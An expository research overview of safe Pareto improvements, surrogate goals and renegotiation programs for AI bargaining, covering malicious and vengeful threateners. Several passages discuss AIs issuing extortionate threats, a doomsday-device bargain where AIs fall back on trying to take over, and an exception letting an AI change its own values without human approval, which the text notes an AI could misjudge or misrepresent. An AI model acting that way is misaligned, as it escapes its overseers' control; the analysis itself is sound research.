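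Kovařík answered that he could see how to make the weaker promise but not the stronger one. To make the stronger promise, the merchant would have to know what it would do in a world where nobody robbed caravans with toy guns, and that world's history might have been quite different. The merchant could leave the matter to a lawyer with orders written before toy guns appeared. That would work for a while, but the orders would need updating as the routes, goods and bandits changed, and anyone who updated them would know about toy guns. Kovařík accepted that advanced AIs might be able to make the stronger promise, but added that they might also come up with safe improvements by themselves, which would make it less useful for people to work on these improvements now.

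The Center on Long-Term Risk has named two conditions that a bargainer might have to meet before others agree to a safe Pareto improvement with it.

- **Participation independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

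An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. Its demand doesn't depend on the other side's choice, so it satisfies the first condition. It violates the second because the prospect of a less harmful conflict raised its demand by 10 points. The same is true of the merchant who orders resistance to all guns. The caravan resists whatever the bandits bring, but if the merchant had been sure that the bandits would come armed, it would have ordered the caravan to give in.

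Participation independence gives the other side a reason to agree, since refusing would not lower the demand it faces. In the table, bandits who meet a caravan ordered to resist get −1 if they have disarmed and −2 if they haven't. But the condition does not protect them from the change in the caravan's orders.

Foreknowledge independence would protect them, but the center is less sure how to argue that it is necessary. One argument for it is that the SPI then can't make things worse with parties who never take part. Suppose the agent demands 60% because it expects an SPI, but its opponent rejects SPIs and demands 50%. Their demands add up to 110%, so they have a real conflict. Without the prospect of an SPI, both would have demanded 50% and settled.

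The condition could also be hard to meet over a long period. The center quotes Oesterheld's worry about a person who plans to hand his resources to an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years. That plan might change many of his decisions in the meantime, such as how he trains his AI systems. Each of those decisions could make the AI that eventually acts for him more demanding, even if he never instructs it to be.

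### Programs that renegotiate

Even if a safe Pareto improvement leaves demands unchanged, each side must still want to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) looks for conditions under which each side would. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Earlier work mostly studied equilibria, in which each program is the best response to the other. This paper assumes only that each player chooses the best program given its beliefs about the other player, and those beliefs can be wrong.

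In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0.

Each player might expect the other to submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot but yields to a program that never yields. The best response is a program that always chooses one's own favourite. If both players reason this way, player 1's assistant chooses slot 1, player 2's chooses slot 2, and they never meet. Neither player has to be very confident that the other will yield to make this mistake. If the only alternative is to accept the other's favourite for a sure payoff of 1, insisting is better whenever the chance that the other will yield is above one in three.

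A renegotiation program contains a default program, which the player would have submitted otherwise, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are better for both players.

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    play my default against it
otherwise:
    X = the outcome of my default against the other's default
    if both programs replace X with the same outcome Y:
        play my part of Y
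    otherwise:
        play my part of X
```

If both programs replace a clash between slots 1 and 2 with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. Each program keeps its stubborn default and still follows it against a program that doesn't renegotiate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more alarming example, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same incompatible demands but then fall back on a less destructive conflict, in which both try to take over without the device.

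DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by wrapping its default in a renegotiation program, mainly assuming the player believes that no opponent will punish it merely for being willing to renegotiate. The player gets at least as much as its default would have got if the two programs agree on a replacement, and exactly as much if they don't. The assumption seems plausible because a renegotiation program that fails to reach agreement behaves exactly like its default, so an opponent has no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

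The proof takes the default as given. Once a player has chosen a default, the program satisfies participation independence, because it makes the same demand whether or not the other side renegotiates. But the proof does not rule out that a player chooses a more aggressive default because it expects renegotiation to soften the consequences. The result therefore settles whether a player would want the improvement, but does not answer Kovařík's objection.

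### Choosing among rival improvements

The renegotiation program works only if both players propose the same replacement for a clash. Player 1 might want every clash to end in slot 1, while player 2 wants slot 2. Both proposals improve on no meeting, but because they differ, the players fall back on the clash. They have the same dispute over the replacement that they had over the original slot. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

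DiGiovanni and colleagues ease the problem by letting each program accept a whole set of outcomes.

1. The programs work out what their defaults would do against each other.
2. If both players could do better, each program announces every replacement that it would accept.
3. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in it beats for both players. Otherwise the defaults stand.

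Suppose player 1 accepts slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player, and player 2 does the same with slot 2. Each player then accepts only outcomes that give the other at most 1. The best outcome they both accept is slot 3, which gives each of them 1. Neither player had to give up the chance of getting its favourite outcome. If player 2 had also accepted slot 1, player 1 would have got 3.

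Accepting more outcomes can also leave a player worse off. Suppose the overlap would have given player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0.8. If player 1 adds slot 3 to its set, the selection rule might choose slot 3 instead, and player 1's payoff would drop from 2 to 1. The programs therefore make their sets depend on each other, so that player 1 can add slot 3 only against opponents with whom it would otherwise get less than 1.

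The players also need to use the same selection rule, much as they need to write their programs in a language both can read. DiGiovanni and his colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over which rule to use, because they can reach the same bargains under any of them by changing their sets. If a rule favours player 2, for example, player 1 can shrink its set until only an outcome it prefers can be selected.

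### A limit on losses

DiGiovanni and colleagues use these conditional sets to derive a minimum payoff for each player, which is its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The economist Matthew Rabin called this pair of minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum.

The table works it out for some of the conflicts described so far, assuming that the players can also agree on lotteries between outcomes.

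| Conflict | Payoffs without renegotiation | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants choose different slots | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Caravan resists armed bandits | −2, −2 | 3, 0 |
| Threatener executes the threat worth 30 (threatener's payoff first) | −10, −100 | 0, −30 |
| AIs fight at even odds over a resource worth 100, losing 10 each | 40, 40 on average | 0, 0 |

In the running example, the target would lose no more by refusing than by paying. This is much better than losing 100, but the size of the improvement depends on the demand. If the threatener could also have demanded 80, paying 80 would also be efficient, and the target's guaranteed minimum would be −80. The guarantee rules out only conflicts that are worse than complete surrender, so it achieves nothing in the last row, where both AIs already expect more from fighting than from giving up the whole resource.

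A higher minimum would create the incentive that ruined the bandits. When they disarmed, a caravan got 9 by resisting and 4 by giving in, so the merchant did better by ordering resistance. If the bandits offer a fallback that gives a resisting caravan 3, the merchant gets the same as it would by giving in to armed bandits, so it gains nothing by being more aggressive. A player can therefore safely accept any fallback that is no better for its opponent than giving in completely. If both players accept all such fallbacks, the sets they accept are sure to overlap, and each player gets at least its minimum.

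More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and his colleagues let the programs renegotiate repeatedly, each time starting from the last agreement. Suppose each player is fairly sure that the other will concede almost everything by the final round. Each then does best by offering only tiny concessions until that round. If both do this, they gain a little every time but still finish barely above the minimum. In the scheduling game they might end up with just over 1 each, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given each of them 2 on average.

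### What the players have to believe

The guarantee also assumes that a player who adds these fallbacks to its set is certain the opponent won't respond by accepting less. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the new outcomes give the opponent nothing to gain at the player's expense, so the opponent has no incentive to change its set for the worse.

The argument has a flaw, which the Center on Long-Term Risk credits Lukas Finnveden with finding. As written, the program offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same type of program, however hard that opponent bargains. Suppose player 2 knows that player 1 will always accept slot 3. Player 2 can then refuse everything except slots 2 and 3. Without the fallback, this would have risked a payoff of 0, but now the worst player 2 can get is 1. Player 1 may therefore miss out on a coin toss worth 2 that player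 2 would otherwise have accepted.

The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it. An opponent who bargained harder would lose the fallback, and with it the reason for bargaining harder. The center thinks this change is straightforward but has not yet confirmed formally that it works.

Another objection is that opponents who never renegotiate may not respond to the details of a program. The proof assumes that they do, and that they therefore treat a renegotiation program like its default. An agent may be wary of using detailed information about others, because they could exploit how it responds, so it might look only at whether its opponent uses SPIs at all. If it takes using SPIs as a sign of softness, it may demand more, which would make being willing to renegotiate a disadvantage.

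The players must also be able to read each other's programs exactly, including how each would have responded to a different program. Otherwise a player can't tell whether its opponent raised its demand because of the SPI. The center suggests that a surrogate goal might make this easier to check. If a principal gives its AI a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to it, the other side may need to verify only that the AI has the goal, because the goal itself gives the AI a reason not to provoke the surrogate outcome.

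In the model, both players choose their programs at the same time, and each knows how much the other values every outcome. The center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument survives if one side moves first, but wants to check this more carefully. Private information could be a bigger obstacle. A party that readily accepts a milder form of conflict may reveal that it feared the original one. To avoid this, a party might refuse an improvement that would benefit it, hoping others will think it tough and offer better terms next time.

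The proofs show that a player can expect to do no worse by renegotiating, given its beliefs, but not that every player expects to gain. DiGiovanni and his colleagues assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate and will accept as many outcomes as possible. A player who found the extra programming slightly burdensome, or who worried a little about exploitation, might leave it out.

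People outside the bargain may also have good reasons to prevent an SPI, because it only has to benefit the parties. Two companies in a price war might both be better off with a less costly way of competing, but their customers would lose the low prices, and in many countries competition law would forbid the agreement.

### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

Oesterheld has pointed out that the case for SPIs has a gap even if everyone trusts everyone else's programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model is better for everyone than the default, in which the delegates play the original game, but this doesn't show that it is better than every other way of instructing the delegates.

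In the Demand Game, suppose each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and Bobbesia has disarmed its commission and given it the agreed artificial payoffs. Aliceland could then drop its own artificial payoffs and tell its commission to always demand the desert. Aliceland would get 2 when Bobbesia's commission yields and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.75.

| Aliceland's instructions | Aliceland's average payoff | Bobbesia's average payoff |
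|---|---|---|
| Default, with armies on both sides | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The agreed SPI | 1 | 1 |
| No army, always demand | 1.75 | 0.25 |

Bobbesia can block Aliceland from departing from the agreed instructions by making its own disarmament conditional on Aliceland's instructions matching them. But either country could also make its cooperation conditional on terms that favour it. When the countries can choose among all these instructions, one pair being better than the default is not enough to show that they should settle on it. The default matters only if they would actually fall back on it.

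One way to close the gap is to find an improvement that works for every strategy a party might consider, so that no default is special. Renegotiation programs are an attempt at this. If Aliceland thinks of a cleverer program than the default, it can use that program as the default inside a renegotiation program and, under certain assumptions about beliefs, expect to do at least as well. This closes the gap only as far as those assumptions hold.

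Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision in two, which gives an agent another reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other commitments. In the first step, the agent only compares having the surrogate goal with not having it, and leaves its bargaining strategy open.

### Closing off the option too early

Early AI systems, or the people who direct them, could make SPIs impossible before anyone has decided whether to use one. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes losing the incentive to use an SPI from losing the ability to use one.

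An AI that locks in a high demand today may destroy the other side's incentive to accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Even if the AI adopts a surrogate goal later, others will see that it set its demand with nothing at stake, and may refuse to threaten the surrogate. Waiting can have the same effect, because a developer that delays could find that its rivals have already committed themselves, which may make an SPI harder to agree on. The center doesn't yet know how serious this danger is, so it can't say how early a developer should commit to an SPI. If foreknowledge independence turns out to be necessary, the order of decisions matters more, because demands chosen before the surrogate goal are more likely to reflect an expectation that conflict will do little harm.

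A rule meant to prevent misalignment could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. Adopting a surrogate goal is a change of values, so it would need approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, however much it would reduce the harm from later conflicts. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult humans, and expects this to add very little risk of misalignment.

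How safe the exception is depends on who applies it. The AI itself would have to judge whether any human is available and whether the new goal is a genuine surrogate. An AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could misjudge or misrepresent both. Developers might make the exception safer by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance and specifying when the AI may adopt it, but they would then have to choose the goal long before knowing what threats the AI would face.

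The center expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without any special effort, but it isn't certain enough to say that developers can ignore the ways of losing that option. It hopes to compile a short checklist of risky commitments and rules for developers and their AIs to consult. It admits that a checklist may miss most of the danger if the main cause is a race to commit first. In such a race, a party could know exactly which option it was giving up and still decide that waiting was too risky.

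## Surrogate goals against an agent that wants the harm

According to one reply to Kovařík's example of the caravan and the bandits, surrogate goals work only on acts that the other side performs solely because the target minds them. A caravan can get bandits to exchange real guns for toy ones because they shoot people only to pressure the merchant, but it can't get them to take worthless goods instead of the cargo, because they want the cargo. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly describe threats as involving a harmful act that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in".

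This clearly excludes harm that is a by-product. A company that diverts a river to water its fields, for example, gains nothing by frustrating a surrogate goal. Malice is less clear-cut. A bandit who enjoys injuring merchants has a use for a real gun that a toy can't serve. But an agent that only wants to frustrate others does things solely because they mind, so a surrogate goal might in principle satisfy it. A surrogate goal's success depends on whether the substitute gives the agent what it wanted from the original act, and even a slight desire for the injury itself can be enough to defeat it.

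### How much malice a surrogate goal tolerates

In the running example, the platinum sphere costs the threatener 9 to make and the original harm costs it 10 to inflict. Suppose the delegate is equally likely to give in to either threat. Both threats then bring in the same concessions, so the threatener only has to compare what happens after a refusal. Making the sphere is worth −9 to it. Inflicting the injury is worth 100s − 10, where s is its harm weight. It prefers the sphere only if

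−9 > 100s − 10,

which means that s must be below 0.01. A threatener that gets more than a cent's worth of satisfaction from each dollar of damage will ignore the surrogate goal.

None of the papers on surrogate goals states this limit, but it follows from a condition given by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Under that condition, the threatener switches to the surrogate threat when carrying it out would be less bad for the threatener than carrying out the original one. If the threatener enjoys the injury, carrying out the original threat is less bad for it.

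A cheaper sphere redirects more malicious threateners, but it also makes threats worthwhile for instrumental ones when the delegate gives in less often.

| Cost of the sphere | Harm weight below which the threatener switches | Concession rate above which an instrumental threatener would threaten the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 25% |
| 9 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 6% |
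| 0 | 0.1 | 0% |

The limit on s is the discount divided by the harm. A surrogate goal without a discount would be perfectly threatener-neutral, but it would redirect no malicious threateners. The limit also falls as the harm gets worse. If the threatener could do 1,000 of harm at a cost of 10, a sphere costing 9 would redirect it only if s were below 0.001. Surrogate goals therefore fail at the lowest levels of malice when the threatened harm is enormous and costs little to inflict, which is also when a principal most needs protection.

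Above s = 0.1, the surrogate goal fails even if the sphere is free. The threatener would then rather inflict the injury than do nothing, so carrying out the original threat involves no net loss that a surrogate could reduce. If it threatened the sphere anyway, perhaps because it thought the delegate would find that threat more believable, it would still want to inflict the injury afterwards, because the surrogate goal doesn't change its wish to do harm.

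Redirection thus fails at much lower harm weights than payment does. In the example, paying the 30 demanded can buy off a threatener with s as high as 0.4. Economists have found harm weights of 0.1 or more in some laboratory participants, and even this mild malice may be enough to make redirection fail.

### Allowing for malice in the discount

Weak malice has the same effect as the private information that Baumann describes as an obstacle to surrogate goals. So if a principal offers a generous discount because it is unsure of the threatener's costs, the discount also gives it some protection against malice.

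In the earlier calculation with uncertain costs, an average discount of 4 redirected 99.8% of purely instrumental threateners to the sphere. A harm weight of s = 0.02 lowers the net cost of the original threat by 2, which halves the effective discount, and 92% of threateners then target the sphere. At s = 0.05, only 24% do.

Baumann notes that making the sphere may be more attractive to the threatener because death threats are illegal, and that principals can combine surrogate goals with any other measure against extortion. Suppose an expected penalty of 20 applies to the injury but not to the sphere. The threatener then loses 30 by carrying out the original threat but still only 9 by making the sphere, so it switches to the sphere if s is below 0.21.

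But the principal gives up some of the protection that the law already provided. With the penalty alone, an instrumental threatener needs a concession rate above 50% to make a threat worthwhile, but once the surrogate goal is added, a rate above 23% is enough. The principal could restore the lost protection by choosing a surrogate that costs 29, but this would bring the limit back down to 0.01.

The delegate could also give in less often to original threats. Suppose it still gives in to half of all threats against the sphere, so such a threat is worth 10.5. A threatener with s = 0.05 loses only 5 by inflicting the injury, so it prefers to threaten the sphere if the delegate gives in to fewer than about 44% of original threats. If the delegate gives in to fewer than 35%, every threatener with s up to 0.1 prefers to threaten the sphere. However, giving in less often leaves threateners worse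 off than before, and it harms the principal whenever someone makes an original threat anyway.

### Whether the swap is still a Pareto improvement

A safe Pareto improvement has to leave every party at least as well off, including a malicious one. If the two sides call off the injury after a refusal, the target's payoff rises from −100 to 0 and the threatener's changes from 100s − 10 to 0. The threatener loses from this change whenever s is above 0.1, the same limit as before. At s = 0.2 it loses 10, so the change isn't a Pareto improvement and the threatener has no reason to accept it.

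This limit is the malicious side's loss from the conflict divided by the other side's loss. It is low when the malicious side loses little by carrying out its threat, but much higher when both sides suffer. If the two AIs that would each lose 10 by fighting over a resource simulate the war instead, an AI with s = 0.2 saves 10 and misses 2 in satisfaction from its opponent's loss. It still gains 8, and it would gain something at any s below 1. The same is true in the Demand Game, where each country gains 4 when the commissions clash without armies. Safe Pareto improvements that replace a mutually destructive war therefore work at much higher levels of malice than surrogate goals that deflect a threat that mainly hurts its target.

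If both sides have a harm weight of 1 and count any loss to the other, their interests are directly opposed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in this case even selling an outsider a security tied to the outcome can't produce a safe Pareto improvement.

Malice also weakens the guarantee from DiGiovanni and colleagues that each player gets at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the running example, this minimum was −30 for the target. But once s is above 0.4, the threatener prefers inflicting the injury to every other outcome in the example. The injury is then efficient, because any other outcome would make the threatener worse off. The target's guaranteed minimum therefore falls to −100, which gives it no protection from the injury.

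### Compensating the threatener for the lost harm

The target could pay the threatener not to inflict the injury. The payment would have to be at least 100s − 10 to leave the threatener no worse off, and at most 100 to leave the target no worse off. A payment can meet both conditions only if s is at most 1.1, or at most 1 if the injury costs nothing to inflict.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general result that leads to the same limit. When players can transfer utility to each other without loss, no safe Pareto improvement can change the payoffs of an outcome in which their combined utility is as high as possible. In the example, the combined utility is 100s − 110 if the threatener inflicts the injury and 0 otherwise. The injury therefore becomes the best outcome by this measure once s passes 1.1. (The result doesn't apply directly to a threatener that also enjoys the target's loss of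 money, since the target can always afford to buy off such a threatener.)

When s is above 1.1, Pareto improvements can even increase harm. A threatener with s = 2 gains 190 from an injury that costs the target 100. It could pay the target 150 for permission to inflict the injury, and both would be better off than if nothing had happened. The Pareto criterion treats pleasure in someone else's pain like any other gain, so it provides no reason to object.

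At lower harm weights, compensation could prevent a lot of harm. With s = 0.2, the target would pay 10 after each refusal instead of suffering the injury. The delegate would still have to treat a refusal as a loss of 100, because otherwise it would always refuse and the threatener would never get its 30. If the delegate gives in half the time, the principal's expected loss falls from 65 to 20, with 15 from concessions and 5 from compensation.

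However, an instrumental threatener that passes for malicious can collect the same compensation. Without compensation, it loses by threatening a delegate that rarely gives in. With compensation, it gets 30 from a concession and 10 from a refusal, so it profits from threatening anyone. A truly malicious threatener with s = 0.2 is no better off with the compensation, because it already valued the injury at 10.

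Compensation also gives principals a reason to build malicious AIs. The necessary payment rises from 10 at s = 0.2 to 90 at s = 1, so a principal interested only in money would earn more by sending a more malicious AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that other AIs may offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful, and a policy of compensating malice would make those worse deals systematic.

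The two sides would also have to agree on an amount. At s = 0.2, any payment between 10 and 100 is better for both than the injury. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of several game sizes and found that payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common, but also tended to make it harder to choose among them.

### An agent that wants to frustrate preferences

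These limits assume that the threatener wants the injury. A spiteful agent, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's sense, instead wants to frustrate preferences, and a delegate's sincere dread of the sphere gives it a preference to frustrate. Researchers haven't tested surrogate goals against such an agent, but the same arithmetic suggests how it would respond.

Suppose the agent cares only about frustrating the delegate it is bargaining with. The delegate minds the sphere as much as the injury, so making the sphere is worth 100s − 9 to the agent, and inflicting the injury is worth 100s − 10. The agent therefore prefers to threaten the sphere, however large s is.

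Spiteful agents are a reason to give a delegate a real aversion instead of a rule for answering threats. The three-step language-model delegates, for example, don't need to mind money being burned. This doesn't matter to an instrumental threatener, who cares only whether they give in, but a spiteful agent would have no real aversion to frustrate. If a delegate with a real aversion could suffer, however, the surrogate goal would shift some of the harm onto the delegate instead of removing it.

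Even a sincere surrogate goal fails if the agent also wants to frustrate the principal. The injury then frustrates both the delegate and the principal, so it is worth 200s − 10 to the agent. The agent prefers the sphere only if s is below 0.01, as before. Spite toward a particular group raises a similar problem, because an agent that hates humans may not care about frustrating an AI delegate.

A very spiteful agent might also make the sphere and inflict the injury, since each is worthwhile once s is above 0.1, even if only the delegate's preferences count. But if the agent has a limited budget, Baumann's scalable surrogate goal, under which larger spheres are worse, could divert its efforts from injuries. Each unit it spends on spheres frustrates the delegate by about 11, compared with 10 for a unit spent on injuries, so it would spend everything on spheres.

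### An agent that wants the principal to suffer

No harmless surrogate can satisfy an agent that wants the principal to suffer, and openness makes this problem worse. To redirect an instrumental threatener, the principal has to show that its delegate minds the sphere. The easiest way is to let others see how and why it built the delegate, but this also shows that the sphere doesn't hurt the principal. An instrumental threatener doesn't care, because the delegate will give in just as often, whereas a malicious one learns that making the sphere would be pointless.

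Baumann's more ambitious idea, a surrogate act that the principal would welcome, works only if the threatener is even less malicious. If the act benefited the principal by 50, a malicious threatener would lose another 50s by carrying it out, and the limit on malice would fall from 0.01 to about 0.007.

An agent that wants suffering may also make a demand only as a pretext, as some hostage-takers do. If it expects a refusal, the original threat is worth only 100s − 10 to it, which is positive only when s is above 0.1. At those values, even a free sphere fails. A surrogate goal therefore can't redirect a threatener that wants only the harm.

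A threatener may have other reasons to want its target to refuse, and some are compatible with a surrogate goal. If it wants to show future targets that it carries out its threats, making an expensive sphere could work just as well as injuring someone. But if it wants publicity, a sphere would probably attract less than an attack.

### An agent that spends the proceeds on harm

Baumann warns that a surrogate goal doesn't stop a malicious agent from gaining power from what it extorts. At the prices in the running example, a concession of 30 pays for 300 of harm, three times the harm threatened. If the delegate gives in as often as before, the surrogate goal doesn't add to this danger, because the agent would have collected the same money with an original threat. It adds to the danger only by allowing threats that wouldn't otherwise have been profitable and by making refused threats cheaper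 for the agent.

The saving can matter, however, to an agent that wants as much harm as possible, no matter who suffers it, and spends all its money on causing harm. If it threatens the sphere instead of the injury, it saves 1 after each refusal but gives up 100 of harm to the principal. It will switch to threatening the sphere only if it can do more than 100 of harm elsewhere with the 1 it saves.

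If an agent that wants the harm accepts the surrogate, it must expect to do more harm in total that way. The principal escapes injury, but others suffer more than the principal would have. An agent with mixed motives might switch for more innocent reasons, such as wanting to keep the money. Still, a malicious agent's switch to a surrogate threat is a poor measure of whether the surrogate goal has reduced harm overall.

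### Choosing without knowing the motive

A principal usually has to choose a surrogate goal before it knows who will threaten it. Baumann points out that if a threatener doubts the surrogate goal, the principal is no worse off than it would be without one. The same is true if a malicious threatener ignores the surrogate goal.

The table compares having no surrogate goal with two ways of using one. In every case, the delegate gives in to 50% of the threats against the sphere, which costs 9. It gives in to either 50% or 35% of the original threats. The threatener keeps its word, so it spares a target that pays.

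| Threatener | Expected loss with no surrogate goal | With a surrogate goal, giving in to 50% of original threats | With a surrogate goal, giving in to 35% of original threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental (s = 0) | 65 | 15 | 15 |
| Weakly malicious (s = 0.05) | 65 | 65 | 15 |
| More malicious (s = 0.2) | 65 | 65 | 75.5 |

Treating both kinds of threat alike is the cautious choice. It lowers the principal's average loss as long as some threateners are instrumental. If one in five threateners is malicious, the loss falls from 65 to 25. The drawbacks are the usual ones for surrogate goals, slightly larger demands and a few threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

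Giving in less often to original threats leaves the principal 50 better off if the threatener is weakly malicious. It leaves the principal 10.5 worse off if the threatener is more malicious, or is an instrumental one that has overlooked the surrogate goal or doesn't believe in it. Giving in less often is therefore better on average if there is more than about one weakly malicious threatener for every five of the others.

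A principal could lose more by relying too much on the surrogate goal. Suppose it expects executed threats to be harmless, so it has its delegate give in to only 30% of threats of either kind. Its expected loss falls from 15 to 9 against an instrumental threatener, but rises from 65 to 79 against a malicious one that inflicts the real injury. The tougher policy is worse on average if more than 30% of threateners are malicious. The worry that safe Pareto improvements will make bargainers more aggressive is therefore more serious when some opponents want the harm, because those opponents won't take part in the improvement.

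A principal that stopped paying for guards or gave up the means to retaliate would be exposed to threateners that its surrogate goal can't redirect.

### What an original threat reveals

Once a principal has a credible surrogate goal, a threatener's choice of threat is evidence of its motive. Suppose 10% of threateners are malicious and always threaten the original goal, while 90% of the rest threaten the surrogate goal instead. The remaining 9% of threateners aren't malicious but still threaten the original goal, because they overlook the surrogate goal or doubt it. More than half of the threats against the original goal then come from malicious threateners.

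The principal could use this information to prepare for an attack or warn others. But it also gives the delegate reason to take original threats more seriously, since a threatener that wants to do the harm is unlikely to be bluffing. The delegate could give in to original threats more often and still be concession-equivalent, because the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition compares only equally credible threats.

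That would draw instrumental threateners back to the original goal. Suppose the delegate gives in to half of the threats against the sphere, and these cost 9 to carry out. An instrumental threatener then does better by threatening the original goal once the delegate gives in to more than 51.25% of such threats. If the delegate gave in to 60% of them, a threat against the sphere would have to cost less than 2 to carry out for an instrumental threatener to prefer it. A few malicious threateners could thus undermine the surrogate goal's protection against instrumental threateners, unless the principal can stop its delegate from acting on what the choice of threat reveals.

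## Vengefulness and the origins of spite in trained systems

Vengefulness combines harm as a means with harm as an end. It may exist only because revenge makes threats believable, but once angry, a vengeful agent wants the harm for its own sake. In the running example, such a threatener's harm weight s is 0 when it makes its demand and 0.2 after the target refuses.

### Anger as a guarantee

Schelling suggested that seeming vengeful could make a threat credible. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), later built a theory of the emotions on this idea. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarizes Frank's proposal that guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat no matter how much they lose by doing so.

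The running example shows how anger can pay.

1. A calm threatener that hasn't bound itself would lose 10 by carrying out its threat. The target expects it to do nothing and refuses.
2. If a refusal raises the threatener's s above 0.1, it will want to carry out the threat.
3. A target that knows this has to choose between losing 30 and losing 100, so it pays.
4. The vengeful threatener gets 30 where the calm one gets nothing, and it never has to do the harm.

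The advantage disappears if targets can't see that the threatener is vengeful, because they then refuse and the threatener loses 10 by taking revenge. This process also puts a lower limit on s but no upper limit. Threateners whose s rises to 0.2 or to 2 collect the same payments and differ only when a target refuses. At that point, a threatener with s = 2 would want more to hold back than the target stands to lose.

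Human anger is partly visible in the face. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment in which online players divided a dollar with a partner who could destroy the whole sum by rejecting the offer. The partner, an actress, first sent a demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, players offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, presumably because players already believed she would reject anything less than half.

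When a threat backed by anger fails to deter, carrying it out hurts the angry person. According to Prospect, Frank's book opens with a massacre in the Hatfield-McCoy feud, in which the killers' revenge only brought revenge on themselves.

*Emotions as strategic signals* objects that Frank's theory relies on constrained maximization, David Gauthier's idea that a rational agent can keep to a cooperative policy even when breaking it would benefit the agent. This objection has less force against an agent whose harm weight actually rises after a refusal, because that agent is doing what it now prefers and needs no special reason to keep to an earlier policy.

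### Before and after a refusal

Suppose the threatener foresees its anger but judges the future by what it wants now, while s is still 0. It sees execution as a loss of 10, as an instrumental threatener would. If half of all targets give in, a penalty of more than 20 for each execution will deter it from making the threat, however vengeful it would later become. If a target has already refused and s has risen to 2, the penalty must exceed 190 to outweigh the threatener's anger and stop it from carrying out the threat.

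An agent that looked forward to its revenge would be harder to deter. At s = 0.2 it would count a refusal as a gain of 10, and it might provoke one on purpose.

A target can also appease a vengeful threatener before it takes offence. Once the threatener has the 30, its s stays at 0 and it has no wish to strike, so the target doesn't need to pay in instalments as it would with a malicious threatener. If the threatener resents only contemptuous refusals, a courteous refusal may be enough. Once the threatener has taken offence, the target would have to offer it at least 10.

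Redirecting the threat to the platinum sphere is harder, because the threatener changes its mind about the sphere.

| What the threatener does after a refusal | Value to it while calm (s = 0) | Value to it once angry (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflicts the injury | −10 | 10 |
| Makes the sphere | −9 | −9 |
| Lets the matter pass | 0 | 0 |

While calm, the threatener would rather lose 9 than 10, so it may sincerely threaten the sphere. Once the delegate refuses, the threatener prefers the injury by 19 and has no use for the sphere, so the surrogate goal attracts the threat without diverting the harm.

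The threatener could prevent this by binding itself while calm. For example, it could put up a forfeit of more than 19, which it would lose unless it made the sphere and spared the principal. But a threatener that can bind itself like this doesn't need anger to make its threats credible, so those that depend on anger probably can't bind themselves this way.

As with other forms of spite, the sphere could satisfy a threatener who resented only the delegate, provided the delegate really dreaded spheres, but not one who blamed the principal.

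### Whether people's revenge tracks deterrence

*What Does Revenge Want?* (McCullough, 2015) argues that people take revenge to deter, and that they find it satisfying when it has stopped the wrongdoer from doing the same again. This is close to the view that people take revenge only to deter others. If that view were right, they would give up revenge wherever it could deter nobody.

Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), in *Revenge*, doubt that people take revenge with deterrence in mind. People do cite deterrence when asked to justify their revenge, and they report feeling better if the revenge has changed something. But the review presents evidence that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact. For example, people take revenge on partners they will never meet again, and vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do. The review concludes that deterrence may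 be "among the least influential" of the immediate causes of revenge.

Both views can be right if deterrence explains why people have the emotion but not what they want when they feel it. Reed and DeScioli make the same distinction for disgust, which protects people from infection but also makes them recoil from a dead cockroach they know is sterile.

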